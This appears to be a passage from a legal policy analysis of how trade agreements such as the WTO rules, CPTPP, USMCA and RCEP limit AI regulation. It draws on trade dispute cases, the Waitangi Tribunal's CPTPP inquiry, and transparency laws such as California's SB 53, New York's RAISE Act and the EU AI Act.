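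Brazil still lost. It had exempted its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The panel thought the exemption harmless because few tyres entered under it. The Appellate Body focused on the reason for the exemption, which had nothing to do with health and slightly undermined the ban's purpose. *Interpreting the Chapeau of GATT Article XX* (Davies, 2009) treats this as a new approach to the chapeau. The approach is demanding for a country in Brazil's position, which had been obeying another international tribunal. An AI regulator that exempted developers from a friendly country to comply with another agreement would run the same risk, however few developers benefited.

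### Tobacco packaging: one measure among many

Since December 2012, shops in Australia have had to sell cigarettes in drab brown packs that have no logos and show the brand name in a standard typeface. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO. In *Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging*, a panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020.

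Australia did not need an exception, so the case is not in Rangel's count. The complainants relied mainly on two other rules. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, given the risks of not meeting it. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property forbids governments from "unjustifiably" burdening the use of trademarks. The first rule involves much the same comparison as the necessity test in the exceptions, except that the complainants had to prove their case on every point.

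Smoking fell after Australia introduced plain packaging, but it was difficult to measure how much the packaging contributed. Australia had introduced larger graphic health warnings at the same time, and it also had high tobacco taxes, public information campaigns and a ban on advertising. The complainants presented statistical studies to argue that plain packs had contributed nothing.

The panel assessed plain packaging together with Australia's other measures. It examined how the packs were meant to work, by making cigarettes less appealing, making the warnings more noticeable and preventing designs from misleading smokers about the dangers. It considered experiments on these effects from before the law and data on sales and smoking rates from after it. The statistics could not separate the effect of the packs from that of the larger warnings, but the panel concluded that plain packaging,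 combined with the other measures, could reduce smoking and had contributed to its decline.

A government still cannot justify an ineffective rule by grouping it with effective ones. Australia had research on the packs themselves, which gave the panel reason to think the packs accounted for some of the effect. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty also recommended that governments consider plain packaging. After the Indian solar case, a government cannot treat such guidelines as a law that its measure enforces, but it can use them as evidence that the measure is likely to work.

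The complainants proposed four alternatives: raising the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, raising taxes, running better public campaigns, and having officials approve each pack design before sale. Australia won because the complainants could not show that any less restrictive alternative would contribute as much to Australia's public health objective at the level of protection it had chosen (Mitchell and Samlidis, 2024, *Protecting Policy Space for Indigenous Data Sovereignty Under International Digital Trade Law*).

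Higher taxes might well have reduced smoking, and Australia already used them. But they would have left companies free to advertise on the pack, the gap Australia wanted to close. Approving pack designs one by one would have addressed this, but some attractive designs would probably have been approved. The Appellate Body found errors in part of the panel's reasoning about taxes and the purchase age, but they did not change the outcome.

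For AI rules, the comparison with taxes may be the most useful part of the case. If a complainant argued that a government should rely on lawsuits for damages instead of regulating AI systems in advance, the government could reply that it already allowed such lawsuits and that they did not address a particular danger. It would have to identify that danger and show how its rule reduced it.

### GM corn: genuine concerns without a risk assessment

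In February 2023, Mexico banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas with immediate effect. The same decree ordered government agencies to phase it out in animal feed and other products, JURIST's *Trade dispute panel finds Mexico import restrictions on US genetically modified corn* (2024) reported. Mexico was the largest export market for American corn, worth $4.8 billion in the first ten months of 2024, according to Opportimes. The United States challenged both measures before a USMCA panel, which ruled against Mexico on 20 December 2024.

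The panel classed both parts of the decree as food-safety measures. Under the USMCA, a government must base such measures on international standards or on a risk assessment suited to the circumstances. CBAN's *Excerpt from the Final Report* (2024) reproduces the panel's finding that Mexico had done neither. The panel also found that Mexico had breached other duties, including the duty to rely on scientific principles.

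Mexicans eat far more corn than most other people, much of it lightly processed, so safety approvals based on foreign diets might underestimate their exposure. This argument deserved investigation, but Mexico had not completed an assessment of the Mexican diet that met the treaty's requirements. The chapter also allows provisional measures where the science is insufficient, if the government seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

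Mexico also relied on exceptions to defend its decree, without success. It invoked the exceptions for public morals and the conservation of exhaustible natural resources in Article XX of the GATT, which also applies to goods under the USMCA. It argued that corn was central to Mexican culture and that modified varieties threatened the genetic diversity of native ones. It also invoked the USMCA's exception for legal obligations to Indigenous peoples, many of whom grow native corn.

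The decree was a poor fit for these aims. Native corn can acquire modified genes when modified seed grows nearby, but the tortilla ban regulated what people ate, and modified corn could still enter the country as animal feed. Mexico could have protected native varieties more directly by controlling planting and the transport of viable seed. The cultural argument suited a rule on tortillas better, but Mexico still had to show that protecting that culture required a ban. A label might have let people choose traditional corn with less effect on trade.

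Mexico's defence also failed under the looser "relating to" test for natural resources. That test requires a real connection between the measure and conservation, and the measure must operate together with restrictions on domestic production or consumption.

The panel accepted that Mexico had acted out of genuine concern and suggested that it pursue the matter through a risk assessment and talks with its partners. Mexico said it would respect the ruling, and in February 2025 it declared the disputed measures without effect. The following month, it amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified corn. The ban addresses the genetic threat to native varieties much more directly than the disputed measures did, and it still allows imports for feed.

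The USMCA's digital chapter does not require rules to be based on a risk assessment, so a Canadian AI law would not breach the agreement merely by lacking one. But if the law broke the source-code clause, Canada would have to prove that the law was necessary, and without an assessment it would be short of evidence.

### Sandeel fishing: good science and incomplete weighing

Sandeels are small fish that puffins, kittiwakes and other seabirds eat. From 26 March 2024, the United Kingdom banned fishing for them in English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters. The EU complained that the ban placed a disproportionate burden on its fishing industry, especially in Denmark. A tribunal decided the case on 28 April 2025, in the first ruling under the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement.

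This case did not involve an exception either. The agreement's fisheries chapter lets each side set conservation measures in its own waters, but it must base them on the "best available scientific advice". It must also have regard to the principle of applying proportionate and non-discriminatory measures while preserving each side's regulatory autonomy. The contents of the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) show that the tribunal considered the scientific advice first and then proportionality, analysing English and Scottish waters separately on both.

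The advice for England relied on a computer model of the North Sea food web, which estimated how ending sandeel fishing would affect other species. The EU challenged the way the model handled deaths from fishing. It also objected that the model put sandeels of different ages and sizes in one group, put different seabirds in another, and did not properly reflect where predators fed. These criticisms were serious. For example, seabirds with chicks have to find food close to their nests, so a larger stock of sandeels far out at sea may not help them.

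The tribunal examined each alleged flaw but did not try to build a better model. It found that the advice was still the best available and both governments had based their decisions on it, so the scientific claim failed. A regulator can therefore act on a simplified model if nobody has a better one, at least under a treaty that requires the best available advice. It should still disclose the simplifications and explain why they do not undermine the result. The tribunal also found that the ban did not discriminate, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025).

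On proportionality, the tribunal weighed the expected benefits against the costs in each area and considered whether an alternative was available, to decide whether the governments had properly taken proportionality into account in their decisions. The Scottish government had, and *The UK-Sandeel Case* reports that the tribunal upheld its ban as proportionate. The decision on English waters failed because the United Kingdom had not properly weighed the economic and social effects on EU vessels. The agreement entitled those vessels to full access during a transition period that ran until June 2026.

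Scotland's consultation included a partial impact assessment and a strategic environmental assessment. The economic analysis in the English consultation was a "de minimis assessment", a short form that British departments use when they expect a measure to cost domestic business little. That form is poorly suited to recording costs that fall mostly on foreigners, and trade tribunals are especially interested in those costs.

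Because the English closure failed on proportionality, it also breached the EU's right of access. RTÉ's *EU wins landmark post-Brexit fishing row with the UK* (2025) reported the ruling as a victory for the EU. The British government emphasized that it had won most of its arguments. Its *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* described the fault as a "procedural error" and said that the government had no legal obligation to reverse the closure. The government could reconsider the decision, weigh the costs properly and perhaps reach the same result.

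A general exception would have been harder to satisfy. The fisheries chapter required the United Kingdom only to "have regard to" proportionality, and the EU had to prove that the United Kingdom had not done so. Under an exception, a careful decision-making process would help only if it produced evidence that the rule was necessary.

### The record a government needs when harm is uncertain

A government might ban AI companion apps for under-16s because it fears that heavy use would make children isolated and dependent. If the ban broke a commitment on services, the government would need an exception, probably the one for health or public morals. Nobody would have data on how children who grew up with such apps fare as adults.

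The government could still make a good case by setting out how the harm occurs and testing each step, as Brazil did with tyres. It could run experiments to test whether the apps encourage children to keep using them when they try to leave, and survey users over several months to see whether they spend less time with friends. If the evidence covered only apps that imitate a romantic partner, a ban on all companion apps would be hard to justify, and the government might have to narrow the ban or find evidence about the other apps.

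The government would also have to state what level of protection it wants and judge alternatives such as time limits, parental controls and warnings by that standard. It would have a much stronger case if it had tried some of them and measured how many children got around them. If it already required parental controls, it could argue, as Australia did about tobacco taxes, that they help but leave part of the problem unsolved.

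The assessment should cover the costs to foreign companies and record why the government accepted them. The English sandeel decision shows that omitting this is risky even when the science is sound. Every exemption also needs a reason connected to the rule's aim. An exemption for companion apps that doctors prescribe could probably be justified on health grounds, while one for apps made by domestic start-ups could not.

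The best time to do this work is before the rule takes effect. Later evidence can help, as it did in the tobacco case, but Mexico's experience shows how hard it is to defend a ban before its risk assessment has been done. The government can make later evidence more useful by collecting figures before the ban starts and introducing measures one at a time. If Australia had changed its packs and its warnings a year apart, it would have been easier to tell which had worked.

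Finally, the government should set a date for reviewing the rule and keep to it. In the 2024 palm-oil case, the WTO panel largely accepted the EU's reasons for limiting biofuels made from crops that tend to displace forests. The EU lost partly because it had not done a timely review of the data that determined which crops the limits covered. An AI regulator's data would go out of date much faster than figures on palm plantations, so a rule based on tests of one generation of apps might need new evidence within a year or two.

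## The Waitangi Tribunal inquiry into the CPTPP's data rules

No trade panel appears to have applied the CPTPP's exception for legitimate public policy objectives, which is attached to its rules on data transfers and server location. In 2021, however, New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal examined the exception in a domestic inquiry into whether the government had endangered Māori interests by accepting those rules. Mitchell and Samlidis describe the Tribunal as the first adjudicative body to make a finding on how much room a digital trade chapter leaves for regulation. The Tribunal found the risk too high despite the exceptions, while Mitchell and Samlidis believe the treaty leaves New Zealand enough room to regulate.

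### What the Tribunal is and what it found

The Tribunal is a permanent commission of inquiry that New Zealand's parliament created in 1975. It hears claims that the Crown, meaning the government, has harmed Māori or is likely to harm them by breaching its duties under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. Those duties include partnership with Māori and active protection of their *taonga*, or treasured possessions. The Tribunal's reading of the CPTPP does not bind trade panels or other governments.

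The claim began in 2016 as a challenge to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the earlier agreement whose text the CPTPP largely adopts. The Tribunal considered it in three stages and left electronic commerce to the last. The claimants argued that Māori data is a taonga, and that the CPTPP removed options the government might need to let Māori govern it. The Crown replied that the agreement preserved those options entirely.

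In *The Report on the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2021), the Tribunal concluded that the Crown had failed to meet the standards of partnership and active protection when it committed New Zealand to the electronic commerce chapter. The Tribunal accepted that protecting Māori knowledge involves questions of digital governance, but it did not directly decide whether Māori data is a taonga.

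In 2020, New Zealand's foreign ministry engaged Mitchell, an Australian law professor, as its expert witness on the chapter. He later wrote an article with Samlidis in which they gave their personal views but defended a position close to the Crown's. The experts in the inquiry disagreed about how to interpret the chapter, and the Tribunal treated their disagreement as a source of risk in itself. It also noted that another government could always challenge a measure that relied on the exception.

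The Tribunal found further signs of uncertainty in a later treaty, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between New Zealand, Chile and Singapore. That agreement's articles on data begin by affirming the parties' existing "level of commitment". The Tribunal took this softer wording to mean that the negotiators had noticed a problem with the CPTPP.

### Why the exceptions were not enough

The Tribunal asked whether the chapter posed a material risk to Māori interests under the Treaty of Waitangi, and expressly set aside the chance that New Zealand would lose a trade dispute. One possible risk was regulatory chill. Jane Kelsey distinguishes chill caused by a specific threat of litigation from "systemic chill", in which officials build the same caution into their ordinary procedures. Systemic chill leaves little evidence, and the Tribunal could not establish how much of it the chapter caused.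 It described chill only as "potentially contributing" to the risk.

The Tribunal accepted that the exceptions, taken together, gave some support to the Crown's argument that New Zealand could still regulate to protect Māori. But it thought the duty of active protection required more than the possibility of such regulation, and concluded that "predominant reliance on exceptions falls short of the active protection standard".

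The CPTPP's special exception for Māori does not fully answer this concern, because it covers only "more favourable treatment" of Māori, and not everything the Treaty of Waitangi requires takes that form. For example, a rule requiring all companies to store everyone's genetic data in New Zealand would protect Māori data without favouring Māori over anyone else. The exception does let New Zealand judge for itself which measures are necessary, and the Tribunal had found at an earlier stage that it offered a reasonable degree of protection.

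The Waitangi Tribunal made no recommendations, because the government had since begun to involve Māori more closely in trade negotiations. When it announced the report, the Tribunal said the remaining challenges were best left to good-faith negotiation between the treaty partners.

Mitchell and Samlidis object that only a trade dispute could formally stop New Zealand from keeping a measure to protect Māori data. They consider a successful complaint unlikely, especially from a government with similar interests, such as Australia or Canada, which are CPTPP members with Indigenous data movements of their own. They also argue that the Tribunal, by its approach, would condemn almost any treaty provision that might affect Māori if no panel had yet interpreted it. In their view, clearer wording in a later agreement does not prove that the earlier wording was harmful, and the Tribunal never said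 how clear a text would have to be.

These are good reasons not to cite the Tribunal's report as proof that the CPTPP forbids such measures, but they are weaker objections to what the Tribunal decided. A government with a sound legal defence may still delay a law to avoid spending years proving its case, and the delay would harm the claimants.

Mitchell and Samlidis suggest that treating the exceptions for data as permissions that limit the duty, rather than as defences to a breach, might ease the Tribunal's concern. A panel that agreed might expect the complainant to prove that a measure fell outside the permission. But the exception refers to measures "inconsistent with" the duty, which sounds much more like an excuse for a breach, so a government should prepare to carry the burden of proof itself.

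### What makes an aim legitimate

The CPTPP does not specify which aims are legitimate. According to Mitchell and Samlidis, WTO adjudicators have read "legitimate" in this context as "lawful, justifiable, or proper", and looked for support in the aims the treaty itself endorses. The CPTPP's preamble mentions cultural identity, Indigenous rights, traditional knowledge, environmental protection and the right to regulate in the public interest. A respondent can more easily defend an aim that appears there, though other aims can also be legitimate.

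Protectionism would almost certainly not qualify as a legitimate aim, because the agreement exists to open markets. This could make data rules harder to defend, since governments often have more than one reason for them. A health ministry may want to keep patients' records private while an industry ministry hopes that local AI companies will benefit from having the records nearby. Only the privacy aim would be legitimate, so the respondent would have to show that the rule's design makes sense as a privacy measure.

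A government might also rely on an aim that nobody had in mind when the CPTPP was signed in 2018, such as preventing a chatbot from repeating private medical details from its training data. Mitchell and Samlidis argue convincingly that the exceptions for data cover such aims. The CPTPP normally uses the word "existing" when it limits a provision to circumstances at the time the agreement took effect, and these exceptions do not contain that word. The preamble also refers to addressing "future trade and investment challenges".

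WTO case law supports the same conclusion. In the dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, the Appellate Body held that the meaning of "natural resources" could evolve. In *China–Publications*, it appeared to approve an International Court of Justice ruling that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty covered services as well as goods, even if the parties had originally meant only goods. "Legitimate public policy objective" is at least as general as either term. A government defending an AI rule would probably find it harder to prove that the rule was needed than to persuade a panel that its aim qualified.

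### Is "required" more lenient than "necessary"?

Under the CPTPP, restrictions on data transfers must not be "greater than are required to achieve the objective". The USMCA uses the word "necessary" instead. Mitchell and Samlidis argue that the CPTPP's wording gives governments more leeway. Treaty interpreters normally assume that different words have different meanings, and the CPTPP's negotiators could easily have written "necessary" here, since they used it elsewhere in the agreement, including in the general exceptions borrowed from the GATS.

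They find further support in the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which forbids measures that are "more trade-restrictive than required". Under a footnote, a measure breaks this rule only if a *significantly* less restrictive alternative is available. The CPTPP's chapter on the subject takes a similar approach. If "required" had the same meaning in the data articles, a complainant could not win by proposing an alternative that was only slightly less restrictive.

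The comparison can also be used against the more lenient reading, because the leeway in the food-safety agreement comes from a footnote that the CPTPP's exceptions for data lack. A complainant could argue that the negotiators knew how to grant this leeway and chose not to. "Required" and "necessary" also often mean the same thing in everyday English. The more lenient reading is reasonable, but a government would be taking a risk if its defence depended on it.

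The choice of word would often make no difference, because a panel would compare the rule with less restrictive alternatives under either agreement. The CPTPP's wording would help mainly where an equally protective alternative was only slightly better for trade.

### Footnote 5 of the USMCA

Footnote 5 further limits the USMCA's exception for data transfers. To defeat the exception, a complainant must show both that a measure treats transfers differently "solely" because they cross a border and that this makes it harder for the complainant's own suppliers to compete.

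The footnote might apply to a proposal like the one Canada's federal privacy commissioner made in April 2019, which suggested that companies should obtain people's consent before sending their personal data out of the country. Under such a rule, an insurer in Toronto might need its customers' consent to send claims data to a processor in Chicago, but not to one in Montreal. The Chicago company would then lose business to its Canadian rival because the data crossed a border. If Canada had instead required consent for every transfer to an outside processor, at home or abroad, the footnote would not apply, even if American companies lost customers.

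The footnote's wording suggests that it goes further than the ordinary bans on unfair discrimination and excessive restrictions, though *More on Exceptions Language in Digital Trade Agreements* raises the possibility that it merely illustrates them. Under the ordinary ban on discrimination, a government can justify unequal treatment by showing that the treatment serves the rule's aim. The footnote does not mention the aim, so on a strict reading Canada could lose the exception even if it had an excellent reason for treating foreign transfers differently.

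Mitchell and Samlidis acknowledge that the USMCA appears stricter than the CPTPP, but think a government could probably still use the exception to protect Indigenous data if it had a legitimate objective and did not discriminate unfairly. They do not explain how a rule that applies only to cross-border transfers would fall outside the footnote. The government would still need a reason other than the data crossing a border, such as weak legal protection abroad.

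### RCEP lets the regulating government decide

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Australia and New Zealand, has similar rules on data transfers and server location. Its exceptions use the word "necessary", but a footnote to each provides that the necessity of the policy "shall be decided by the implementing Party". A complainant therefore could not defeat a measure by persuading a panel that a less restrictive one would have worked.

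RCEP's exceptions still prohibit arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. If Australia restricted transfers of health data to one RCEP country but allowed them to another with weaker privacy laws, its right to decide what is necessary would not excuse the difference. As signed, however, RCEP excluded its electronic commerce chapter from dispute settlement, so another government could complain but not obtain a ruling.

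Governments that wanted to judge necessity for themselves wrote that into RCEP, and New Zealand did the same in the CPTPP's exception for Māori. The lack of similar wording in the CPTPP's data rules weakens any claim that they leave the decision to the regulator. The word "required" may give regulators some leeway, but a CPTPP panel can still review their decisions.

### The case that these clauses undermine data policy

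Leblond (2021), in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, is much less confident about the exceptions than Mitchell and Samlidis. He uses Canada as an example because it belongs to both agreements and wants people to trust companies and governments with their data. He concludes that Canada's commitments "could ultimately negate the effectiveness of future data protection policies".

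Much of his argument rests on the work of the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, who doubted that the CPTPP's exception would protect rules that keep personal data in the country. Geist also questioned the privacy commissioner's consent proposal. Canadian privacy law already holds a company responsible for personal data it passes to others, so a complainant could argue that also requiring consent would restrict transfers more than protecting privacy requires.

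This is a serious objection because the less restrictive alternative is Canada's own long-standing policy. Canada could hardly call it impractical, so it would have to show that the policy protected people less well than consent would. Canada would still have a good reason to demand more if companies had repeatedly lost control of data abroad and the commissioner had been unable to hold them to account.

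Leblond also cites an earlier work in which Mitchell and Neha Mishra warned that exceptions based on the GATS might not cover every aspect of restrictions on data flows, and that they did not let a panel consider trust in the internet as a whole. This does not necessarily contradict Mitchell's later view, because the GATS has a closed list of aims, whereas a respondent using the exceptions for data can name trust itself as an aim. The USMCA offers less of this flexibility because its article on server location has no such exception.

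Leblond's conclusion is therefore better supported for the USMCA than for the CPTPP. It is a warning about what could happen, since no panel has tested a Canadian data rule under either agreement.

### A worked example: health data for training AI models

Suppose Canada passes a law that requires companies training AI models on patients' records to use servers in Canada and bars them from sending the records abroad. A Japanese developer and an American developer want to train cancer-screening models on their servers in their home countries. Japan complains under the CPTPP, and the United States complains under the USMCA.

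Neither digital chapter applies to information that a government holds, or that a company holds or processes on its behalf. Mitchell and Samlidis would interpret "on behalf of" according to the facts, such as whether the government would ordinarily have access to the information, whether the company processes it for a public purpose, and whether a private company would ordinarily hold it. A research database that the federal government hired a cloud company to run would probably be excluded.

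It is less certain that the exclusion covers hospital records, because the provinces run most of Canada's public health care. Leblond points out that the CPTPP defines a "Party" as a state or customs territory and defines regional governments separately, so the exclusion might not cover provincial records. Canada could reply that if it is responsible for a province's rules, it would be odd not to treat the province's records as its own. Records from private clinics and health apps would clearly fall within the chapter, so the hypothetical dispute here concerns those.

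In a CPTPP case, Japan could easily show that the law restricts data transfers and requires local servers. Canada would then rely on the exceptions attached to both articles. Protecting patients' privacy is a legitimate aim, but if a minister had promoted the law as a way to give Canadian AI companies an advantage, Japan would cite that statement against Canada.

The law would favour companies that already had servers in Canada. Mitchell and Samlidis argue that such an advantage is not arbitrary if it follows naturally from a restriction that serves a legitimate aim. Canada would struggle to defend the law if it also barred foreign-owned companies from training models on records that never left the country, because that condition would do nothing to prevent transfers.

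Japan and Canada would probably argue mostly about alternatives. Japan could propose that developers remove identifying details, accept contractual duties to protect the records, or send them only to countries with strong privacy laws. It would add that Canadian law already holds companies responsible for data they send abroad. Canada would need evidence that these safeguards had failed or were likely to fail, for instance because its regulator could not inspect a foreign data centre or make a foreign developer delete the records.

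Canada would also have to deal with the trained models. AI models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so a model trained in Canada could carry private details abroad in its weights. If Canada's law kept the records in the country but let companies export the models without checks, Japan could reasonably ask how much privacy the law protected.

A ban on sending any health data abroad would probably fail, even if "required" is the more lenient word, because records without identifying details could often leave safely. Canada would have a fair chance if the law covered only identifiable records, required models to be tested before export and allowed transfers to places with equivalent protection. Canada would also have to relax the server requirement to match. Otherwise, companies could send the records abroad but not use them there.

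Canada could also invoke the general exceptions, particularly the one for enforcing privacy laws. Article 29.7 of the CPTPP might offer another defence. Under it, a government does not have to allow access to information if disclosure would be contrary to its law or the public interest. The article has no necessity test, but Mitchell and Samlidis consider it an uncertain basis for restricting data, because if it covered such restrictions, a government could escape its commitments just by passing a law.

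The same law would be harder to defend against the United States under the USMCA. The ban on transfers would probably fail because of footnote 5, though Canada would have a better chance if it allowed transfers to places with equivalent protection.

For the server requirement, Canada would have to rely on the general exceptions, most likely the one for enforcing other laws, such as those requiring a clinic to keep records confidential. Canada would be wise to plead the same exception for the ban on transfers. The United States would propose the same alternatives as Japan. It could also cite the three governments' statement in Article 19.8 that restrictions on personal data should be proportionate to the risks. Leblond expects that statement would guide a panel.

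Canada could reduce the risk under both agreements by letting companies train models on identifiable records in any facility that meets certain security standards and admits Canadian inspectors, regardless of its location. An American or Japanese facility could then qualify on the same terms as a Canadian one. However, Canada would depend on inspections in another country and might need that country's permission to carry them out.

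## Transparency duties: published safety frameworks, incident reports and training summaries

A duty to disclose information usually restricts trade less than a rule on where companies may keep data, because developers can still train and run their models wherever they like and sell the same product. California, New York and the EU have adopted such duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. A trade complaint would be more likely to challenge the thresholds that determine who must comply than the disclosures themselves.

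### What developers must publish and report

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year and that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

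A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of unreleased model weights. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

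Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. Smaller developers of frontier models mainly have to publish basic facts, such as each model's intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies most of these duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a statement of its ownership, offices and contacts. Large developers share the cost of the state office that administers the act. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), they must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce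 it.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whatever its revenue. The company must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following an official template, and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for businesses that build on the model. Developers of openly released models are mostly exempt from preparing these documents but must still publish the training summary.

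| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| The public receives | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same | Summary of training content |
| The regulator receives | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus registration every two years | Technical documentation on request |
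| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; Article 55 requires prompt reports for models with "systemic risk" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### When a description might become an algorithm

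None of these duties restricts data transfers or requires local servers. The RAISE Act requires developers to disclose the address of each office they have in New York, but it doesn't require them to open one. Its registration rule is not a quota, because any developer can register.

The source-code clauses also do not seem to prohibit these duties. A safety framework describes a company's procedures, and nobody could rebuild the software from it. A summary of training data describes what went into the model, not the code that processed it. Both American laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

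The line is less clear under the USMCA, because that agreement also protects an "algorithm expressed in that source code". A complainant could argue that a written description gives access to the algorithm if it is exact enough for a programmer to reproduce the steps. For example, a requirement to publish the precise rules a safety filter uses to decide which questions to block might breach the clause, because the filter's code contains the same rules. A duty to state which dangers the filter addresses and how often it failed in tests would not breach the clause.

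The AI Act's technical documentation duty comes closest to requiring disclosure of an algorithm. An annex to the act requires a description of the model's training methods, its main design choices and what it is designed to optimize, and a full description could amount to the training algorithm in prose. The EU runs little risk of breaching a trade agreement here because it has no source-code clause with the United States, and its clauses with Japan and the United Kingdom mention source code but not algorithms.

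A Canadian law with the same requirement would be more open to challenge under the USMCA. Canada could instead ask for a general account of training methods and save detailed questions for investigations of particular incidents, which the agreement's carve-out for regulators covers. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so its later rules could also come closer to conflicting with the agreement than the act does.

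### How a neutral threshold can discriminate

A law can break an equal-treatment promise without mentioning nationality. Under Article XVII of the GATS, even identical treatment is less favourable if it "modifies the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic suppliers. A panel would compare the law's effect on foreign services as a group with its effect on competing domestic services as a group. An American developer could not prove discrimination just by naming one Canadian rival below the threshold, because many American companies might be below it too.

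An unequal effect may also have a cause other than discrimination. In a WTO dispute decided in 2005, the Dominican Republic required all cigarette companies to post a bond of the same amount. The bond cost importers of Honduran cigarettes more per pack because they sold fewer packs. The Appellate Body found that this did not treat the imports less favourably, since the difference came from market share, not foreign origin.

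A government could likewise argue that its revenue threshold catches American developers because they are large. But the Dominican bond applied to every company, while a threshold exempts some, and the government chooses where to set it. Later rulings have also read the cigarette decision narrowly.

The wording of each commitment affects how much the law's purpose matters. The USMCA's services chapter, like its investment chapter, compares suppliers "in like circumstances", so Canada could defend a threshold under the services chapter on public welfare grounds without an exception. Article 19.4, on digital products, has no such wording. Under the GATS, a good reason for disadvantaging some competitors matters only under an exception, as *Argentina–Financial Services* established.

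Under the chapeau, the panel would examine the reason for the difference in treatment, and the respondent government would have to show that this reason fits the aim of the law. That can be difficult for a revenue threshold, because revenue measures the size of a company, not the danger of its models. A start-up with revenue of $400 million might train a model as capable as one from a company fifty times larger. The government could reply that a large company has more users, so a fault in its model could harm more people.

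Governments also set revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance, a reason that has little to do with safety. That reason might still count, because in the dispute over seal products the Appellate Body treated the link between a difference in treatment and the law's aim as one of the most important factors, but not the only one.

Both American laws limit the problem by requiring all frontier developers to report incidents, whatever their revenue, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A complainant against a similar law could argue that the duty has little practical effect on smaller ones.

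### What the legislative record can show

California's legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The words "behind the frontier" would help a defence because they connect small size with lower risk. Without them, the finding would express only a concern about costs.

Another finding is that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be needed. A respondent could cite this to show that the legislature had followed the evidence on risk. But the finding would count against the respondent if a small company released a dangerous model and the legislature did nothing. SB 53 provides some protection against this by requiring a state department to assess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes.

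New York's record is less helpful. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act originally used computation to define a large developer, and that the state later substituted California's revenue threshold. Matching California simplifies compliance, but that is not a safety reason for using revenue. If another country copied the amended act, a complainant could cite the original definition as evidence that a legislature can define large developers without using revenue.

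The most damaging evidence would be a politician's statement that a law was meant for American companies. In 2019, the United States investigated a French tax on digital services that applied to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue from those services and €25 million in France. USTR (2019) noted that American companies led the world in the services France had chosen to tax. According to IELP Blog's *The Discrimination Standard under Section 301* (2019), USTR later concluded that the tax discriminated against these companies, relying on French officials' statements, the choice of services and the revenue thresholds. No panel reviewed this finding. A panel could use the same kinds of evidence, but it would give the French government a chance to rebut it.

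### The fight over size-based rules

Canada's digital services tax nearly led to a ruling on whether revenue thresholds are discriminatory. The tax applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and more than C$20 million in revenue from Canadian digital services. In August 2024, the United States requested consultations under the USMCA, citing its chapters on services and investment (USTR, 2024). The complaint invoked the promise of equal treatment for services and their suppliers, according to Mondaq's *The United States Challenges Canada's Digital Services Tax*. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would rescind the tax, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, so no panel ruled on the thresholds.

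American industry groups want trade agreements to restrict such rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in its *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* that the EU's Digital Markets Act uses revenue, market value and user numbers to select seven "gatekeepers", five of them American. It says it has catalogued more than 90 foreign measures that disadvantage American technology companies and wants the USMCA to guard against policies that target them.

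The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include several of the largest technology companies, has extended the campaign to AI. CCIA (2026) complained to the US government about AI regulation and licensing mandates in Brazil, India and the EU. In March 2026, it welcomed a US government report on trade barriers that listed "asymmetric platform regulation", meaning rules that bind only some platforms.

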